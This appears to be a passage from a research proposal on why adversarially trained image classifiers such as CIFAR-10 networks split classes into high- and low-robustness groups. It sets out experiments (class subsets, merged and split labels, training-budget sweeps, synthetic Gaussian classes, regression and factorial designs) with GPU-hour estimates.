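ImageNet is a better source of classes than CIFAR-100. With 300 ten-class problems, each CIFAR-100 class would appear in about 30 problems, so the results would be far from independent. Each ImageNet class would appear in only about three. Most ImageNet classes also have about 1,300 training images, enough to train on 1,000 and hold out 300 for testing. The standard error for a class near 50% accuracy would then be about 3 points, compared with 5 points using CIFAR-100's 100 test images per class. With images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, each problem would take about one GPU-hour, or about 300 GPU-hours for the whole set.

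Testing the similarity explanation requires problems that contain a group of similar classes, which random draws would rarely produce. In CIFAR-100, a random set of ten classes includes four from one superclass only about once in 200 draws. Half the problems should therefore be constructed deliberately, with four similar classes and six that resemble neither those four nor one another. Each class should appear in some problems with similar classes and in others without them, so that low robust accuracy is not blamed on similar classes when the class has it in every problem.

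The distances would come from an ordinarily trained network, before any adversarial training. With 300 problems, even a correlation of about 0.11 between block structure and G would be significant at the 5% level.

If the split rate were near 5% in both the deliberate and the random problems, there would be no split for the four causal explanations to explain, though any of them could still account for the unevenness. A high split rate unrelated to block structure would count against the similarity explanation. It would count against learning difficulty if the same class were often in the high group in one problem and the low group in another. Splits in problems whose classes were all about equally hard under ordinary training would count against boundary placement. Splits that appeared equally often whether or not the classes' robust features overlapped would count against shared features.

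### Changing a class's company

*DAFA* has already shown that cat can be the weakest or the strongest of five classes, depending on the other four. Tian and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, including truck, but counted only the images that the first network had mistaken for the removed class and the new network got right. That count leaves out images that only the new network gets wrong, so it doesn't give the change in automobile's robust accuracy.

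Removing any class also removes one possible wrong answer and a tenth of the training images, which may itself change accuracy on the remaining classes. Each removal of a similar class therefore needs a comparison with the removal of an unrelated one. For example, automobile accuracy could be compared after removing truck or deer, and deer accuracy after removing horse or ship.

The TRADES network of Tian and colleagues already classifies 80% of attacked automobiles correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. A stronger test attack, perhaps 12/255, would show the effect of removing the truck class more clearly.

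Another experiment would remove horse and measure the change in deer's robust accuracy, then do the reverse, to test whether boundaries favour easy classes. If they do, removing horse, the easier of the two, should raise deer's accuracy a good deal, while removing deer should raise horse's only a little. If only the distance between the two classes matters, the gains should be about equal. If the classes share features, deer could instead lose accuracy when horse is removed, because the network would learn less about the features that separate both from cat.

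To test whether similarity between classes explains the split, one could adversarially train one model to classify frog and the four vehicles, and another to classify frog, bird, cat, deer and dog. If the explanation is right, frog's robust accuracy should be close to the vehicles' in the first model and drop towards the other animals' in the second. If it is about the same in both, the other classes probably don't determine frog's place in the high group.

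A more systematic version would train on many five-class subsets of CIFAR-10. Training once on all 252 would take about 630 GPU-hours. A balanced selection of 18 would be enough for a first look, with each class in nine subsets and each pair of classes together in four. Three runs of each would take about 135 GPU-hours. If a class kept nearly the same robust accuracy in all nine of its subsets, that would be evidence against the similarity and boundary-placement explanations, and evidence that the difficulty lies in the images.

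### Merging and splitting labels

Merging cat and dog into one "pet" label removes the boundary between the two classes without changing the pictures. In the TRADES network of Tian and colleagues, relabelling without retraining would raise accuracy on attacked cats from 26.2% to 51.6%. The true figure for that network is lower, because an attack that aimed to avoid both labels would find more errors. The experiment would test whether a network trained with the merged label does better than relabelling alone.

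Nobody appears to have published this experiment with adversarial training, but three studies have covered parts of it. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared coarse and fine labels on unaltered images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only the labels "animal" and "vehicle" told the two groups apart with 98.42% accuracy, compared with 99.20% for networks trained with the ten original labels.

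*Feature Averaging* (2024) made a similar comparison under attack. It trained one ResNet-18 on the ten CIFAR-10 labels and another on two groups of five classes. To compare them on the two-group task, it summed the ten-label network's scores within each group and took the difference. The ten-label network was more robust. The experiment used PGD only to test the networks, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training. If it does, merging labels tends to reduce robustness, so a merged pet class that fails to improve would not by itself refute the similarity explanation.

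Experiments that merge classes therefore need their own controls. Separate networks would merge cat with dog, automobile with truck, and cat with ship, and each would be compared with a ten-label network whose scores are combined only at the end. Each merged class should keep half the images from each of its two original classes, so that it has no more training data than the other classes. Running these six conditions three times would take about 90 GPU-hours.

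If merging cat and dog produced a pet class no more robust than the ten-label network's combined cat and dog outputs, while the merged automobile–truck class improved, that would suggest the boundary with dog was not what limited cat's robustness. If a smaller share of pets were mistaken for frog, deer or bird, that would support the shared-features explanation, because the features cats and dogs have in common would now be evidence for a single class. The boundary-placement explanation predicts no such drop, and it would lose support if errors towards the strong classes fell as well.

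Splitting a robust class into narrower ones is a stricter test of learning difficulty. If learning difficulty explains the two groups, the same pictures would have to move from the high group to the low one. CIFAR-10 has no labels for types of automobile, and a random division would be useless because no network could learn it, but ImageNet has suitable labels. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) merged similar ImageNet classes into broad ones for adversarial training, and its list could also be used to split them. Its dog class combines 118 ImageNet classes and its frog class only three, so the classes would need equal numbers of images before being compared.

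One could then train with all dogs under one label, and again with two, four and eight labels, at about one GPU-hour per run on small images. If similarity between classes explains the split, robust accuracy on the exact label should fall with each division, while accuracy counting any dog label as correct should hold steady or rise. If the new subclasses stayed as robust as the undivided class, that would be strong evidence against the similarity explanation.

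### Raising the training budget from zero

The smallest training budget was 4/255 in the experiments by Ma and colleagues and 2/255 in those by Wei, Wang and colleagues, so both skipped the range in which an ordinary network first becomes robust. The proposed version would cover 17 budgets, from zero to 8/255 in steps of 0.5/255. Training three networks at each budget would take about 250 GPU-hours in total.

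It would be better to adjust the test attack for each network until average accuracy is 50% than to fix it at 8/255. A fixed attack of that size would make the comparison uninformative, because networks with small training budgets would misclassify nearly every image in every class.

The choice of scale also matters. The table restates the cat and automobile figures of Xu and colleagues as accuracies, and its last row gives the odds of a correct answer for automobile divided by the odds for cat.

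| | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Robust network, unaltered images | Robust network, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, correct (%) | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Automobile, correct (%) | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| Difference (points) | 9.5 | 28.7 | 48.4 |
| Ratio of odds | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

The difference grows fivefold in percentage points but only by about a third in odds, and that smaller increase could be chance, since the ordinary network made only 18 errors on automobiles. For dog and ship, the odds ratios are 3.1, 5.4 and 2.9, which show no steady growth. Much of the apparent widening may therefore occur because ordinary accuracies are close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences in percentage points. Four classes are too few to show whether the ordinary accuracies of all ten already form two groups on the odds scale, but anyone with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network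 could check that in minutes.

Shah and colleagues' results also depend on the measure. They report that networks with higher overall scores have a wider gap between their best and worst classes. The smallest gap in any network is 0.11 and the largest is 0.43. Relative to the average score, though, the network with the largest gap has less inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.19 for the network with the smallest gap.

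In *DAFA*, raising the TRADES weight β from 1 to 9 lifted average robust accuracy from 43.7% to 49.9%, but the gap between the average and the worst class barely changed, from 27.7 to 29.0 points. If robustness training causes that gap, a small weight on it is apparently enough.

The shared-features explanation would lose support if the gap grew steadily with the budget and never sped up, since faint features should stop being useful once the attacker can reverse them. This evidence would be weak, though, because growth could also look steady if different features failed at very different budgets. If the gap opened suddenly, within one or two steps, that would count against the similarity and unequal-spread explanations, whose models change smoothly. The boundary-placement explanation also requires hard classes to lose accuracy as easy ones gain it, so it would lose support over any range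 of budgets in which both gained equally. The learning-difficulty explanation would lose support if ordinary accuracies showed no sign of two groups, even when expressed as odds.

### Synthetic classes with known causes

Synthetic classes make it easy to change the distance between two classes without changing much else, which nobody can do with real images, and the runs take minutes. Xu and colleagues ran a two-class version, drawing points around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) with variances of 2 and 1, and training with a perturbation budget of 0.5. For both a linear classifier and a small neural network, the robust boundary was closer to the wider class. A ten-class version has been proposed but not run.

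One experiment would give ten classes the same spread but place four of them closer together. Suppose the centres of those four are 4 units from one another and every other pair of centres is 8 apart. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the attacker can move a point by 1 in any direction. With boundaries halfway between the centres, robust accuracy is about 67% for the four close classes and 99% for the other six. Moving the four to 6 units apart raises their accuracy to about 94%. The arrangement of the centres alone produces these groups, so a trained network would be informative only where its results differed from these figures, for example by showing a wider gap.

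This experiment keeps all class centres equally far apart and varies how widely each class is spread around its centre. In the first version, the standard deviations rise in even steps from 1 to 2. In the second, four classes have a standard deviation of 2 and six have a standard deviation of 1. The theories of boundary placement predict a gradual range of accuracies in the first version and two groups in the second. They would be wrong if, in the second version, the gap between the groups were no wider after adversarial training than when the same attack is run on an ordinarily trained classifier.

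The most useful version of the experiment may be one in which the distances between classes and the spreads within them both vary in even steps, so that no explanation based on the classes predicts two groups. If adversarial training still produced two groups in repeated runs with different class centres, something in the training itself would be pushing classes away from intermediate accuracies, which no published theory of robust fairness predicts.

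Shared features need a separate experiment, because sharing a feature also brings two classes closer together. The experiment would give some classes common features and strengthen their individual features until all the distances between classes were equal again. If robust accuracy then stayed equal too, sharing would matter only by bringing classes closer, so it would be hard to call sharing a separate explanation.

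### Regression over 100 or more classes

*DAFA* compared robust accuracy with distance and with variance, one at a time, over ten classes. The proposed regression uses all the predictors together over at least 100:

$$\log\frac{A_k}{1-A_k}=b_0+b_1 d_k+b_2 s_k+b_3 c_k+e_k$$

Here d_k is the average distance from class k to its three nearest classes, s_k is its spread in their direction, c_k is the log-odds of its clean accuracy, and e_k is the residual. All three predictors should be measured on an ordinarily trained network, using images outside the test set. The overlap between the classes' robust features could be a fourth predictor, but measuring it would require a robust network, which brings back the circularity problem. Some CIFAR-100 classes have a robust accuracy of zero, which has no finite log-odds, so the fit should use the counts of correct and incorrect images.

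With 100 classes, a correlation of 0.20 is significant at the 5% level, whereas with ten classes it must reach 0.63. Training five networks on CIFAR-100 would take about 25 GPU-hours. ImageNet could take less compute, because robust networks are already public. Running PGD on the 50,000 validation images takes at most a few GPU-hours per network and gives 1,000 class accuracies, but each is based on only 50 images and has a standard error of up to 7 points.

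Shah and colleagues scored five such networks. Going by the class codes in their table, the weakest class was velvet in three networks, and sidewinder and maillot in the other two. (They call the first of these viaduct, but the code belongs to velvet.) Sidewinder is one of many snakes in ImageNet, and maillot, a swimsuit, appears there as two nearly identical classes. Similarity would predict this, but three extreme cases out of 1,000 classes are only anecdotes.

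Similar neighbours probably lower a class's clean accuracy as well as its robust accuracy, so including clean accuracy, c_k, in the equation could hide a real effect of distance. One should therefore fit the equation both with c_k and without it. If distance has no predictive value even without c_k, the similarity explanation fails. If c_k adds no predictive value once distance and spread are in the equation, "difficulty" is probably just another name for those two. If the boundary-placement explanation is right, b₂ should be clearly negative.

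The regression could fit the differences between classes well even if the classes didn't form two groups, so the 100 accuracies need a separate dip test. If the actual accuracies have two peaks but the fitted values don't, the predictors don't account for whatever causes the split.

### Causes that act together

Experiments that change one thing at a time can miss causes that strengthen each other, as in *DAFA*'s two-class model. The table gives the difference between the two classes' error under attack, in percentage points, with the same settings as before.

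| | Centres 8 apart | Centres 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | 0 | 0 |
| One class twice as wide | 2 | 24 |

If the classes start out equal and distant, moving them closer produces no difference, and widening one class alone produces a difference of 2 points. Making both changes produces a difference of 24 points, which is 22 more than the sum of the separate effects. Those 22 points come from the interaction between distance and spread, so it makes little sense to divide them between the two.

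Similarly, cat may be weak on CIFAR-10 because it has close neighbours, few robust features of its own and hard pictures, with each problem making the others worse. This could help explain a gap between the two groups if the weak classes had several of these problems and the strong classes had at most one.

A factorial design trains networks on every combination of the factors. For real images, four factors with two settings each would be manageable:

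- the other classes are similar to the class of interest or dissimilar to it;
- the classes have equal weights or the weights from *DAFA*, which move boundaries;
- training uses ordinary labels or softened labels, which Wei, Guo and Wang found to preserve shared features;
- the training set includes its hardest images or replaces them with easier ones of the same class.

This gives 16 combinations. With five classes per problem and three runs of each combination, the cost is about 120 GPU-hours for each class studied. Cat, deer, frog and automobile would be a sensible first four. For any two factors, the interaction is

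$$I=(A_{11}-A_{10})-(A_{01}-A_{00})$$

where A₁₁ is the class's robust accuracy with both changes, A₀₀ with neither, and the other two with one each. The scale has to be fixed in advance here as well, because an interaction in percentage points can disappear in log-odds.

Each of these settings changes more than one cause. Softened labels also reduce robust overfitting, which hard images make worse, and *DAFA*'s weights depend on which classes are similar. The synthetic classes don't have this problem, so the same design should be tested on them first, with distance, spread and feature overlap as the factors. If real and synthetic classes showed the same interactions, the imperfect settings would matter less.
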